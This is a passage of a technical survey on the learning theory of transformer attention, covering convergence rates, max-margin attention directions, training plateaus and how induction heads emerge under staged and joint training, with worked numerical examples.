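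Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from zero weights in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, and cover many tasks at once. A teacher model generates the correct answers as

$$f^*(X) = \sigma(V^* X S^*),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the $T$ tokens. Each column of $S^*$ contains $q$ entries equal to $1/q$ and zeros elsewhere, so each output averages $q$ fixed positions. The matrix $V^*$ then transforms the average, and $\sigma$ is either the identity or a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One teacher of this form is a convolutional layer with average pooling, a standard component of image recognition networks. Another is sparse token selection with a fixed set of positions.

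The student is a one-layer transformer whose attention scores depend only on orthogonal positional encodings. Gradient descent trains its merged key-query matrix and its value matrix jointly on the population squared loss, with standard normal tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that for long enough sequences and after an initial period, the excess loss after $s$ steps satisfies

$$\underline c\, \frac{q T^4}{\eta s} \;\le\; L - L_{\text{opt}} \;\le\; \bar c\, \frac{q T^4}{\eta s},$$

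where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the loss of the teacher itself, caused by noise in the labels, and $\underline c$ and $\bar c$ are constants. Most convergence theorems give only the upper bound. The lower bound shows that the slow final phase is real and not a weakness of the proof.

The rate comes from the softmax. Near the solution, the loss is proportional to the square of the share of attention on wrong positions. This share shrinks like $e^{-C}$ as the score advantage $C$ grows, and the gradient with respect to $C$ is proportional to $e^{-2C}$. So $C$ grows only like $\tfrac12 \ln s$, the share falls like $1/\sqrt s$, and the loss falls like $1/s$.

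Longer sequences require many more training steps. Doubling $T$ multiplies the excess loss by 16 for the same $\eta s$, partly because the loss sums the errors of all $T$ outputs. The theorem also limits the step size $\eta$ to the order of $T^{-5/2}$, so at the largest permitted step size, doubling $T$ means it takes about 90 times as many steps to reach the same excess loss.

A second theorem drops the assumption of a normal distribution at test time and requires only that the inputs and labels have bounded second moments. The labels need not come from the teacher. For such data, the student's loss exceeds the teacher's by at most order $1/\sqrt s$. This bound shrinks more slowly than $1/s$ because the student's remaining errors can now correlate with the teacher's, so they affect the loss directly as well as through their squares. Zhang and colleagues construct labels for which this happens.

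In experiments on synthetic data, the training loss fell like $1/s$, and the loss on inputs from an exponential distribution fell like $1/\sqrt s$. In another experiment, the teacher was a convolutional layer trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The student's value matrix reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's kernels. The student's attention weights matched the teacher's except for patches at the edge of the image, which were almost always blank, so the student could learn little from them.

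A model trained on the fixed positions 4, 90 and 151 is useless if the task changes to positions 5, 91 and 152. If the query specifies the positions, the model instead learns to compare encodings, which works for any set of positions. Zhang and colleagues show that for token selection, both versions minimise the same function of an output weight and a score advantage, up to a factor of $T$, so they are about equally hard to optimise.

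### Tokens marked by their content

In single-location regression, which Han and Ghoshdastidar used to compare training procedures, the position of the relevant token changes from input to input. No query indicates the position, so the model must recognise the token from its content. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. The model must learn two orthogonal unit vectors, $k^*$ to identify the relevant token and $v^*$ to compute the answer from it. Each input has $L$ tokens of dimension $d$. The relevant token has mean $\sqrt{d/2}\; k^*$ and variance $\gamma^2$ in every coordinate, while all coordinates of the other tokens have mean 0 and variance 1. The answer is the relevant token's inner product with $v^*$, plus noise. With $\gamma^2 = \tfrac12$, all tokens have the same expected squared length, so the model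 cannot find the relevant one by its length.

Marion and colleagues replace the softmax with the error function, an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to 1, and the model outputs

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{erf}\big(\lambda\, X_\ell^\top k\big)\; X_\ell^\top v .$$

Each token now gets its weight independently of the others, so the loss has an exact formula. With $d = 400$, $L = 10$, $\lambda = 0.1$, and $k$ and $v$ already correct, the relevant token has an average projection of 14.1 on $k^*$ and gets a weight of about 0.95. The other weights are typically around 0.1 in size and of either sign. The squared error, excluding label noise, is 0.11. It is 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero, and 0.47 for the best linear predictor if all positions are equally likely to be relevant. The linear predictor does poorly because it needs a fixed weight for each position, and no position is relevant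 often enough for a large weight to reduce the error.

The training theorem covers gradient descent on the population loss that updates $k$ and $v$ jointly and rescales both to length 1 after each step. If the steps are small enough, the two vectors converge to $(k^*, v^*)$ or to $(-k^*, -v^*)$, which gives the same predictions. The theorem assumes that $k$ starts orthogonal to $v^*$, $v$ starts orthogonal to $k^*$, and $k$ and $v$ start orthogonal to each other, and choosing such a start requires knowing $k^*$ and $v^*$ in advance.

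The theorem may extend to random starts, since random vectors in high dimensions nearly satisfy these conditions, but no one has proved this. In experiments, random starts led to the correct vectors when $\lambda$ decreased during training, but not reliably when $\lambda$ was constant, as it is in the theorem. In the runs with decreasing $\lambda$, $v$ aligned with $v^*$ much faster than $k$ aligned with $k^*$, so the model again learned the output before the attention.

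### Why attention weights grow without limit

In sparse token selection, the loss approaches zero only if the score advantage $C$ tends to infinity. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* by Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) describes this growth for general finite datasets with labels $Y = \pm1$. Training changes only the attention weights, not the output vector $v$, and the loss decreases as the output times the label increases. If the usefulness of token $t$ is defined as $Y v^\top x_t$, the output times the label is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' usefulness. This average reaches its maximum only when the most useful token gets all the attention, but a softmax with finite scores always gives some to the other tokens. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues to improve the loss.

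What can converge is their direction. With a merged matrix $W$ and query $z_i$ for sequence $i$, the limiting direction is that of the solution to

$$\min_W \|W\|_F \quad\text{such that}\quad (x_{i,\text{best}} - x_{i,t})^\top W z_i \ge 1$$

for every sequence $i$ and every token $t$ other than the best one. The norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves, a classical method that separates two classes of points by the widest possible margin. Here it separates the best token in each sequence from the rest.

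An example with two sequences of two tokens each shows why the margin matters. The first sequence contains $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$, and the second contains $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Both labels are $+1$ and $v = (1,1)$, so the first token in each sequence is the useful one. Let both sequences have the same query $z$ of length 1, and write $p = Wz$. The useful token's attention score then exceeds the other token's by $2p_1$ in the first sequence and by $p_2$ in the second. If the loss is minus the sum of the two outputs, gradient flow from zero gives the following values.

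| Time | $p$ | $p_2/p_1$ | Attention to the useful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | along $(4,1)$ | 0.25 | 50% and 50% |
| 10 | $(2.1,\ 1.9)$ | 0.87 | 98.6% and 86.5% |
| 1,000 | $(4.5,\ 6.9)$ | 1.53 | 99.99% and 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | $(7.9,\ 13.8)$ | 1.74 | over 99.999% in both |

At first $p_1$ grows faster because the first sequence has a longer and more useful token. But the gradient from each sequence shrinks exponentially with the lead of its useful token, so the sequence with the smaller lead soon has the larger gradient. The two leads, $2p_1$ and $p_2$, grow approximately as $\ln 8t$ and $\ln t$. Their ratio tends to 1, so the direction of $p$ approaches $(1,2)$. This is also the direction of the max-margin solution $p = (\tfrac12, 1)$, the shortest vector that satisfies $2p_1 \ge 1$ and $p_2 \ge 1$. The direction converges very slowly, and the attention is almost perfect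 long before the direction is close to its limit.

### Separability and local convergence

The max-margin problem has a solution only if some $W$ ranks the best token first in every sequence. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that such a $W$ exists for almost all datasets if $d$ is at least the number of sequences and at least $T - 1$. An embedding dimension of 768 is enough for 768 sequences of up to 769 tokens each, far less than a language model's training data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

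Separation is impossible if two sequences have the same query and the same two tokens but need opposite choices. *Understanding Language Models* (Li, 2025), a thesis, covers such conflicts in next-token prediction. For each query, the training data define a graph with arrows from the correct next token to the other tokens in its context. Tokens on a common cycle have no consistent order of priority. The trained model selects the highest-priority group of tokens and outputs their weighted average. The result is similar when the output layer is nonlinear and needs several tokens at once. According to Tarzanagh and colleagues, the growing part of $W$ removes the unwanted tokens, while a finite part sets the proportions of the rest.

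Even when the data are separable, gradient descent may learn to attend to the wrong tokens. Suppose a single sequence has tokens $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$, with usefulness 1, 0 and ½. From $p = (0,0)$, gradient flow moves along $(-1,1)$ and gives more and more attention to the best token. From $p = (4,2)$, the third token starts with 99.2% of the attention and the best token with only 0.09%. Most of the remaining attention is on the useless second token, so training increases the third token's lead over both of the others. The weights keep growing along $(2,1)$ forever, and the output stays near ½ although 1 was possible.

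Tarzanagh and colleagues call such directions locally optimal. They prove that gradient descent on the merged matrix converges to a locally optimal direction from a suitable initialization, but their proof of convergence to the globally best direction requires extra geometric conditions. In their experiments, convergence to the globally best direction was more likely when $d$ was larger.

The limiting direction also depends on which weights are trained. With separate key and query matrices, the relevant norm is the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours low-rank matrices. The proof covers the weights that minimise the loss under a size limit, as that limit is relaxed. The evidence that gradient descent reaches the same solution is experimental. Changing the optimiser can also change the direction, and there are separate margin results for Muon.

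### How long the plateau lasts

The margin results describe the end of training, but in practice the time at which the loss starts to fall often matters more. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) calculates this time for a model with one free attention score per position. The inputs are $T$ random tokens of dimension $d$, with variance $1/d$ per coordinate, and the target is $W^* x_T$ for a fixed matrix $W^*$. The model must learn to attend to the last token and to apply $W^*$ to it.

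From zero weights, two numbers again describe training: the size $w$ of the output matrix along $W^*$, and the lead $g$ of the last token's score over the others. Near the start, gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + g}{\sqrt d\, T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt d\, T} .$$

The output matrix moves first, as usual from zero weights, and then each speeds up the other. The loss falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ after a time of about

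$$\frac{\sqrt d\, T}{2} \ln\big(2\varepsilon \sqrt d\, T\big).$$

If we ignore the logarithm, doubling the sequence length doubles the length of the plateau, and doubling the dimension lengthens it by 40 per cent. The equations are accurate only near the start of training, but simulations of the full gradient flow showed almost the same growth in plateau length.

Repeating the relevant token within a sequence shortens the plateau. If the token appears $B$ times, it gets $B$ times as much attention from the start, so the theory predicts a plateau about $B$ times shorter. In simulations, the plateau length was $1.51\, T^{0.99} B^{-0.99} d^{0.49}$.

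The second kind of repetition is across sequences. With probability $p$, the relevant token is always the same special vector. The output matrix soon learns what to do with this one vector, which gives attention a useful gradient early, and better attention then speeds up learning of everything else. The predicted plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\, T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}} .$$

For $d = 64$, it is 1.8 times shorter at $p = 0.2$ and 4 times shorter at $p = 0.5$. The simulations matched this closely, even when Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss on data without repetition. The advantage is temporary, because in the long run the model learns the rarer directions more slowly.

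They also trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, using Adam. The relevant position varied, and an extra input feature marked it. The plateau lasted for about $0.76\, d^{1.29}\, T^{0.80}\, B^{-0.80}$ steps. It still depended on the same quantities, but much more strongly on the dimension $d$ and somewhat less strongly on the sequence length $T$ than the theory predicts. Changing the optimiser, architecture or task details changed the exponents, so the simple model predicts the direction of each effect better than its size.

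In a last set of experiments, the model saw a list of token pairs and then the first token of one pair, and had to output the second. The time until it reached 5 per cent accuracy grew as the number of different tokens to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the number of pairs therefore made learning take almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for pairs is so large because two attention layers have to learn sparse patterns together. Repetition within the sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, but too much repetition led to overfitting. For example, if the queried token always appears several times, the model can output the most frequent second token, but that rule fails when every pair appears only once.

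## Learning to recall from the context, one layer at a time

A transformer needs two attention layers working together to complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the sequence. The standard circuit for this is the induction head, which Bietti and colleagues describe as ubiquitous in transformer language models. Each of its layers is useful only if the other works, so their joint training is hard to analyse. Several proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming that the layers are trained one at a time.

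### How an induction head works

Suppose the sequence so far is $c\,a\,b\,d\,e\,a$. An induction head predicts $b$, because $b$ followed $a$ the last time $a$ appeared. A single attention layer has trouble with this rule. By comparing tokens, it can match the current $a$ to the earlier $a$, but nothing at the position of $b$ shows that $a$ came before it.

In the first layer of an induction head, each position uses the positional encodings to attend to the position before it, and adds a copy of that position's token to its own vector. The copy has to use different directions from the position's own token so that later layers can tell the two apart.

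| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $d$ | $e$ | $a$ |
| Copy from the first layer | – | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $d$ | $e$ |

The second layer compares the current token with these copies instead of with the tokens themselves. The current token is $a$, and only position 3 has a copy of $a$, so the second layer attends to that position. The output weights then turn the token there, $b$, into the prediction.

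Before training, the first layer's attention is uniform, so each position receives the average of the tokens up to and including its own. The share of $a$ in these averages is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3 at positions 1 through 6. A second layer that looks for $a$ would therefore attend most to position 2 and predict $a$ instead of $b$. A perfect first layer doesn't help on its own either, because its copies have no effect until the second layer uses them.

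However, the averages contain a weak signal. The share of $a$ at the position of $b$ is 1/3, slightly above the mean of 0.27 over all six positions. With enough data, a gradient step can pick up such small differences.

### Three steps, from the output backwards

Bietti and colleagues study an artificial language with a few trigger tokens. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same token, its successor, but the successor changes from sequence to sequence. For example, an "s" might follow every "t" in one sequence and a "k" in the next. All other characters follow each other as often as they do in a small collection of Shakespeare's text, which has a vocabulary of 65 characters. The model can store these statistics in its weights, but it has to find the triggers' successors in the context. From the second occurrence of a trigger onward, an ordinary two-layer transformer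 predicted its successor with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent.

For the theory, they simplify the two-layer model. The token, positional and output embeddings are random and frozen. So are the value matrices, and these random maps provide the separate directions for the copies. The query matrices equal the identity. In this model, an induction head consists of three associative memories:

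$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_k e_k\, (R_1 e_k)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_k u_k\, (R_2 e_k)^\top .$$

Here $p_t$ is the encoding of position $t$, $e_k$ and $u_k$ are the input and output embeddings of token $k$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the frozen random maps of the two layers. The first matrix links each position to the one before it, the second links each token to its copy, and the third links each attended token to the prediction of that same token.

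The proof considers one trigger per sequence and $N$ equally likely tokens. The loss counts only the prediction after the second occurrence of the trigger, at the last position $T$. All three matrices start at zero, and each receives one gradient step on the population loss.

1. The output matrix comes first. Attention is uniform, so this matrix receives an average of the whole sequence. The correct answer is always in the sequence, while any other token is there only by chance. The step therefore links each token to itself, with a strength of about $\eta/(NT)$ for step size $\eta$. Predictions are still close to chance, since an average does not show which token came after the trigger.
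2. The second layer's key matrix is next. Attention to a token now raises that token's logit, so the gradient favours the position that holds the answer. The trigger comes just before this position, so its share in the average there is higher than at a typical position. This is the weak hint from the example, and the step uses it to link each token to its copy.
3. The first layer's key matrix is last. The second layer now looks for copies of the trigger. If the position that holds the answer attends more to the trigger, it gets a higher score in the second layer. The trigger is always one place back, so the step links each position $t$ to position $t-1$.

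Training in stages removes the feedback between the layers. Each step updates one of the three matrices from zero, where its gradient has an explicit formula, and holds the other two constant. Large steps can then make the attention sharp. Bietti and colleagues state the theorem informally and simplify the model further. In the second step, only the first layer's outputs serve as keys, and in the third, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax.

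The theorem also needs a large vocabulary. In the second step, the signal is of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length, while the bound on interference from other tokens is of order $T/N$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. The signal is certain to dominate only if $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. The experiments used sequences of 256 characters, so $T^2$ is about 65,000, but there were only 65 different characters. They therefore test whether the same learning order appears far outside the conditions of the proof.

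In one experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the ordinary character statistics from the loss and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations. The key matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned its links even with both key matrices frozen, though the predictions remained poor. The second layer's key matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's was with the second's frozen, but training them together seemed to help both. The first layer also learned to attend to the previous position much faster at early positions. This fits the third step, where the strength of the link from $t$ to $t-1$ is proportional to $1/t$ and to the probability that the trigger first appears at $t-1$.

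When all the trainable matrices were trained jointly on the full task, the model learned the ordinary character statistics first. The output matrix also improved early, while the key matrices took longer. Later, the output matrix and the feed-forward layer began to compete. The curves looked similar in a more realistic model with trainable embeddings, a nonlinear feed-forward network and layer normalisation.

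The data strongly affected how quickly recall appeared. Recall took longer when triggers were fewer, rarer or varied between sequences. Models trained on random successors also recalled unusual successors better than models trained on typical successors. This may be because the feed-forward layer can often predict a typical successor, which leaves little error for the induction head to learn from.

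### Learning which position matters

The previous token is not always the relevant one. In a list of questions and answers, for instance, each answer depends on its own question, and each question is independent of everything before it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that a two-layer transformer can learn such a pattern of dependence from data.

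Their sequences follow a hidden graph in which each position has at most one parent, an earlier position on which its token depends. The graph is the same for all sequences, but each sequence has its own random rule $\pi$, where $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of token $s'$ at a position whose parent holds $s$. Tokens at positions without a parent follow the long-run frequencies $\mu$ of this rule. The last token, $s_T$, is uniformly random, and the model must predict a token drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_T)$. The model can store the graph in its weights, but it has to estimate $\pi$ from the context.

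The model uses one-hot vectors for tokens and positions. It appends the output of each attention layer to the existing vectors instead of adding it, which keeps the copies separate. In the proof, only two matrices train. The first, $A$, has one score for each pair of positions, and its softmax gives the first layer's attention $\alpha_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j$. The second matrix compares tokens and starts at $\beta_0$ times the identity, with $\beta_0$ small. The second layer's score for position $i$ is then

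$$\beta_0 \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf 1[s_j = s_T],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output is the attention-weighted average of the tokens, read directly as probabilities.

Training has two stages, both with gradient descent on the population cross-entropy. The first stage trains $A$ from zero, with the second matrix frozen. Since $\beta_0$ is small, the second layer's attention is nearly uniform, and the model predicts roughly the frequencies $\mu$. If position $i$ now attends more to $j$, the token $s_i$ gets more weight in the output whenever $s_j = s_T$. This is an improvement if $s_i$ is more likely after $s_T$ than it is in general. Averaged over all sequences, the benefit is

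$$g_{ij} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right] - 1,$$

and for an alphabet of $S$ tokens, the gradient is approximately

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, \alpha_{ij} \Big( g_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, g_{ik} \Big).$$

A position's score rises if the position is more useful than the attention-weighted average, as in the letter model of Han and Ghoshdastidar. The gradient is also proportional to $\beta_0$, so the first layer could not learn if the second layer started at exactly zero.

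### Why the parent wins

If $j$ is the parent of $i$, then $g_{ij}$ equals

$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\right] - 1,$$

which is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, given the rule. It measures how far they are from being independent, and it is zero if they are independent.

For any other earlier position, $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two mutual informations, the one between $s_i$ and its parent and the one between $s_i$ and $s_j$. The data-processing inequality states that information cannot increase along a chain of dependence. Any information that $s_j$ has about $s_i$ must come through the parent, so the second mutual information cannot exceed the first. Nichani and colleagues' assumptions on the rules make the inequality strict, so the parent's score grows fastest.

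In one example, the sequences use only two distinct symbols, and each symbol depends on the one before it. In half of the sequences, each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. In the other half, the probability is 0.1, so the symbols usually alternate. The middle row of the table shows what would happen if all sequences were of the first kind.

| Distance from $i$ back to $j$ | 0 | 1 (parent) | 2 | 3 |
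|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_{ij}$, both kinds of sequence | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |
| $g_{ij}$, only repeating sequences | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

When the data contains both kinds of sequence, attending to the parent has the largest benefit. If it contained only repeating sequences, attending to the same position would have the largest benefit. Nichani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the rules average out to uniform probabilities, which makes $g_{ii}$ exactly zero. Their experiments draw the rules from a distribution with this property.

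The first stage continues until almost all attention goes to the parent. Positions without a parent have a benefit of zero everywhere, so their attention stays approximately uniform. The second stage freezes the first layer and trains the second. By symmetry, the second matrix can only strengthen or weaken the match between equal tokens, and the proof shows that the match grows stronger. The last position then attends mostly to positions whose parent holds the same token it does, and the model averages the tokens at those positions.

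If the hidden graph is a chain, each token's parent is the previous token and the result is an induction head. The head averages over all earlier occurrences of the current token instead of copying from one. If $b$ followed $a$ twice and $c$ followed $a$ once, then at the next $a$ the head predicts $b$ with probability 2/3 and $c$ with 1/3.

The theorem bounds the excess over the lowest possible loss by a constant times

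$$\frac{\ln T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that is smaller when the rules allow very rare transitions, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. The effective length $T_{\text{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of end points in any connected part of the graph, so for a chain it equals $T$. It must exceed some polynomial in $S$ and $1/\gamma$. The guarantee may improve very slowly. If the exponent were 0.1, halving the bound would take sequences about a thousand times longer, even without the logarithm. But the trained model also works for new rules, even ones that are very unlikely under the training distribution, as long as no transition is too rare.

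Staging keeps the second layer weak while the first layer learns, so the formula for $g_{ij}$ remains valid throughout the first stage. In joint training, the second layer would also grow and change this formula. Fixing most of the weights at zero also removes many ways training could go wrong. Nichani and colleagues also trained all the weights of the full model, with one head per layer. The same three blocks of weights grew as in the simplified model, and the first layer recovered the hidden graph for a variety of graphs. This is good evidence that the simplified model describes the solution well, though it does not show that training passes through the two stages.

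### Several parents and a feed-forward network

In natural text, the next word usually depends on more than one earlier word. Nichani and colleagues construct a solution for several parents that uses one first-layer head for each parent, and their trained models learn it. They don't prove that training finds this solution, because the heads would first have to become different from one another. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by initializing each head to attend more to a different position.

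Their data are $n$-gram Markov chains, in which each token depends on the tokens at $n$ fixed distances back. These distances are the same in all sequences, but the rule changes. The model has three trainable parts:

- $H$ first-layer heads, each with one score for every distance up to a window size $M$, with $H = M$ in the simplest case;
- a feed-forward network with one coefficient $c_{\mathcal S}$ for each small set $\mathcal S$ of heads;
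- a single number $a$ that sets how sharp the second layer's attention is.

When head $h$ copies the token $h$ places back, the second layer's score for position $l$ is $a$ times

$$\sum_{\mathcal S} p_{\mathcal S}\, \mathbf 1[\text{the histories match on } \mathcal S], \qquad p_{\mathcal S} = \frac{c_{\mathcal S}^2}{\sum_{\mathcal S'} c_{\mathcal S'}^2} .$$

The histories are the tokens before position $l$ and the tokens before the one to be predicted. If all the weight is on the set $\{1,2\}$, the model searches for earlier positions where the two preceding tokens match the two before the token to be predicted. After $a\,b\,c \dots d\,b\,e \dots a\,b$ it predicts $c$, whereas an ordinary induction head would split its prediction between $c$ and $e$. Chen and colleagues call this a generalised induction head.

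Gradient flow on the population cross-entropy trains the parts one after another. First, the feed-forward network selects one set of distances, and the weight on every other set decays exponentially. Then the first-layer heads for the selected distances concentrate on them at a polynomial rate. Finally, $a$ grows, quickly at first and then slowly, and the second layer's attention sharpens.

### Which history the model selects

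During the first stage, the coefficient of each set grows at a rate that depends on a modified mutual information. It multiplies the information in a history by the probability of that history, because a rare history seldom has a match in the context. If all histories are equally likely and there are $d$ different tokens, it is simply

$$\tilde I(\mathcal S) = \frac{I(\mathcal S)}{d^{\,|\mathcal S|}},$$

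where $I(\mathcal S)$ is the ordinary $\chi^2$ mutual information and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of distances in the set.

Suppose there are three tokens and two parents. The information about the next token is 0.5 for one parent alone and 1.2 for both together. The modified values are $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ and $1.2/9 \approx 0.13$, so the network selects only the one parent. Favouring short histories makes sense in a short context, where exact matches of longer ones are rare. But $\tilde I$ does not depend on the length of the context, so the network would still select only one parent in a very long context, where using both would give better predictions. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a generalised induction head, but not to the lowest possible loss. When there is only one parent, the network always selects it, which agrees with the result of Nichani and colleagues.

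More of the first layer's final form comes from the initial weights than the three stages suggest. With three heads, the condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem requires each head to give almost 99 per cent of its attention to its own distance before training begins, even in the most favourable case. In their experiment, the heads started at about 91 per cent. Under the theorem's condition, the first layer starts close to its final form and the second stage only completes it, although Chen and colleagues describe the heads' different starts as slightly breaking the symmetry.

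The analysis of the last stage is also limited, because it follows $a$ only up to $(\ln L)/8$, where $L$ is the context length. At that limit, with $L = 100$, a matching position gets only about 1.8 times as much attention as a non-matching one. The difference from an exact generalised induction head is at most of order $L^{-1/8}$, so halving this bound requires a context 256 times as long. In the experiment, $a$ kept growing throughout the last stage.

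Training in stages lets Chen and colleagues study how the model chooses distances while the heads are fixed, and then how the heads learn once that choice is made. They argue that the stages should also appear in joint training because the three parts learn at different speeds. They tested this with three tokens, contexts of length 100 and parents one and two places back, training everything at once, including additional query, key and value matrices in the first layer. At first, the wrong set of distances, $\{2,3\}$, dominated. The correct set overtook it later and the loss fell sharply, but its weight only reached about 0.6, while two other sets kept about 0.2 each. In the staged experiment, the correct set took over almost immediately and its weight approached 1. The solutions are similar, but the staged theorem does not predict that joint training would favor the wrong set first.

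### Recall with the first layer already in place

Another simplification is to supply the first layer's result with the input. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) represent each position by the sum of two vectors, one for its own token and one for the previous token. All these vectors are orthogonal, so a vocabulary of $N$ tokens needs at least $2N$ dimensions. One layer of linear attention can then complete the induction head.

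Each sentence ends with a trigger $q$ that also appears at least once earlier in the sentence, followed each time by the same token $y$. The distribution of sentences is otherwise arbitrary. The value and readout matrices are fixed so that attention to a token raises that token's logit. The key-query matrix has the form $\sum_q \lambda_q\, e_q\, \tilde e_q^\top$, where $e_q$ represents $q$ as the current token and $\tilde e_q$ represents it as the previous one. Only the numbers $\lambda_q$ are trained, starting from zero.

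If the pair $q\,y$ occurs $C$ times, the logit of $y$ is $C\lambda_q$ and all other logits are zero. The loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{C\lambda_q}}{e^{C\lambda_q} + N - 1},$$

which always falls as $\lambda_q$ rises. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang use normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length before each step. With a single trigger, only the sign of the gradient remains, so $\lambda_q$ increases by exactly the step size $\eta$ each time, whatever the sentences look like. After $t$ steps, the model predicts the correct token with a probability of at least

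$$\frac{e^{\eta t}}{e^{\eta t} + N - 1}.$$

For 50,000 tokens and $\eta = 0.1$, this exceeds one half after 109 steps. From then on, each step reduces the loss by about a tenth or more. This is called linear convergence because the logarithm of the loss falls along a straight line. Ordinary gradient descent would slow down here because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

With several triggers, the theorem states that $\lambda_q = \eta t/|Q|$, where $|Q|$ is the number of triggers. This requires the gradients for all triggers to be equally large, which an arbitrary distribution of sentences does not guarantee. Even if they are equal, dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length would give $\eta t/\sqrt{|Q|}$. The convergence result is therefore clearest for one trigger.

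The same probability bound holds when the successor is a token that never appeared as a successor in training. The model locates the correct position by the trigger before it, and the fixed value and readout matrices can copy any token, so the ability to output new tokens comes from the construction. Training only strengthens the attention.

A further theorem shows that the whole key-query matrix, trained freely from zero with ordinary gradient descent, need not approach the hand-built form. In an example with one trigger and two possible successors, the cosine similarity between the trained and hand-built matrices tends to only 0.58. The proof for new successors relies on the hand-built form, so it doesn't cover the freely trained matrix.

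### Why the layers train in different orders

Bietti and colleagues train the first layer last and Nichani and colleagues train it first because they start from different weights. Bietti and colleagues start the later weights at zero, so they have to train those weights first, as in the letter model. Nichani and colleagues fix the output and start the second layer with a small preference for equal tokens, which gives the first layer a gradient immediately. The small positive $a$ in Chen and colleagues' model has the same effect.

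| Proof | Architecture and embeddings | Trained weights at the start | Training | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Two attention layers; random embeddings | Output matrix and two key matrices at zero | One gradient step each: output, second layer, first layer | Population loss; vocabulary much larger than the sequence length |
| Nichani and colleagues | Two softmax layers; one-hot embeddings | First layer at zero, second at a small multiple of the identity | Gradient descent: first layer, then second | Population loss; sequences much longer than the alphabet |
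| Chen and colleagues | Two softmax layers and a feed-forward network; one-hot embeddings | Each head almost fixed on its own distance, second layer close to zero | Gradient flow: feed-forward network, first layer, second layer | Population loss; long sequences |
| Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang | One linear attention layer; orthogonal embeddings that include the previous token | One number per trigger, at zero | Normalised gradient descent in a single stage | Population loss; any sentences in which the trigger has one successor |

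## Learning to recall from the context when all layers train together

The staged proofs hold one layer fixed while another trains. When all layers train at once, the loss of a two-layer model usually falls a little, plateaus and then drops suddenly.

Steady growth in the weights can produce this shape. Suppose a circuit works only if two weights $u$ and $v$ are both large, so that its effect on the output is $uv$. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight, and near zero, gradient flow roughly follows $du/dt = v$ and $dv/dt = u$. If both weights start at 0.01, they grow as $0.01\,e^t$ and reach 1 at $t = 4.6$. Halfway there, at $t = 2.3$, each weight has grown to 0.1, but their product is only 0.01, so the circuit has had almost no effect on the loss.

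An induction head has three interdependent parts: the first layer, the second layer and the output weights. While these parts are still weak, the model can also learn simpler ways to predict the next token.

### From single tokens to pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, train transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. They draw a new chain for every sequence, with two or three symbols and uniformly random transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the context. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before, and $j$ came next in $c_{ij}$ of those cases, the best estimate for $j$ after $i$ is

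$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $k$ is the number of symbols. This is the bigram strategy, since it counts pairs of adjacent tokens. The simpler unigram strategy counts how often each symbol occurs in the sequence and ignores the current one.

With two symbols and a very long sequence, the average loss is 0.69 for uniform guessing, 0.56 for the unigram strategy and 0.48 for the bigram strategy. The unigram strategy, which counts single symbols, therefore achieves about 60 per cent of the possible improvement over uniform guessing.

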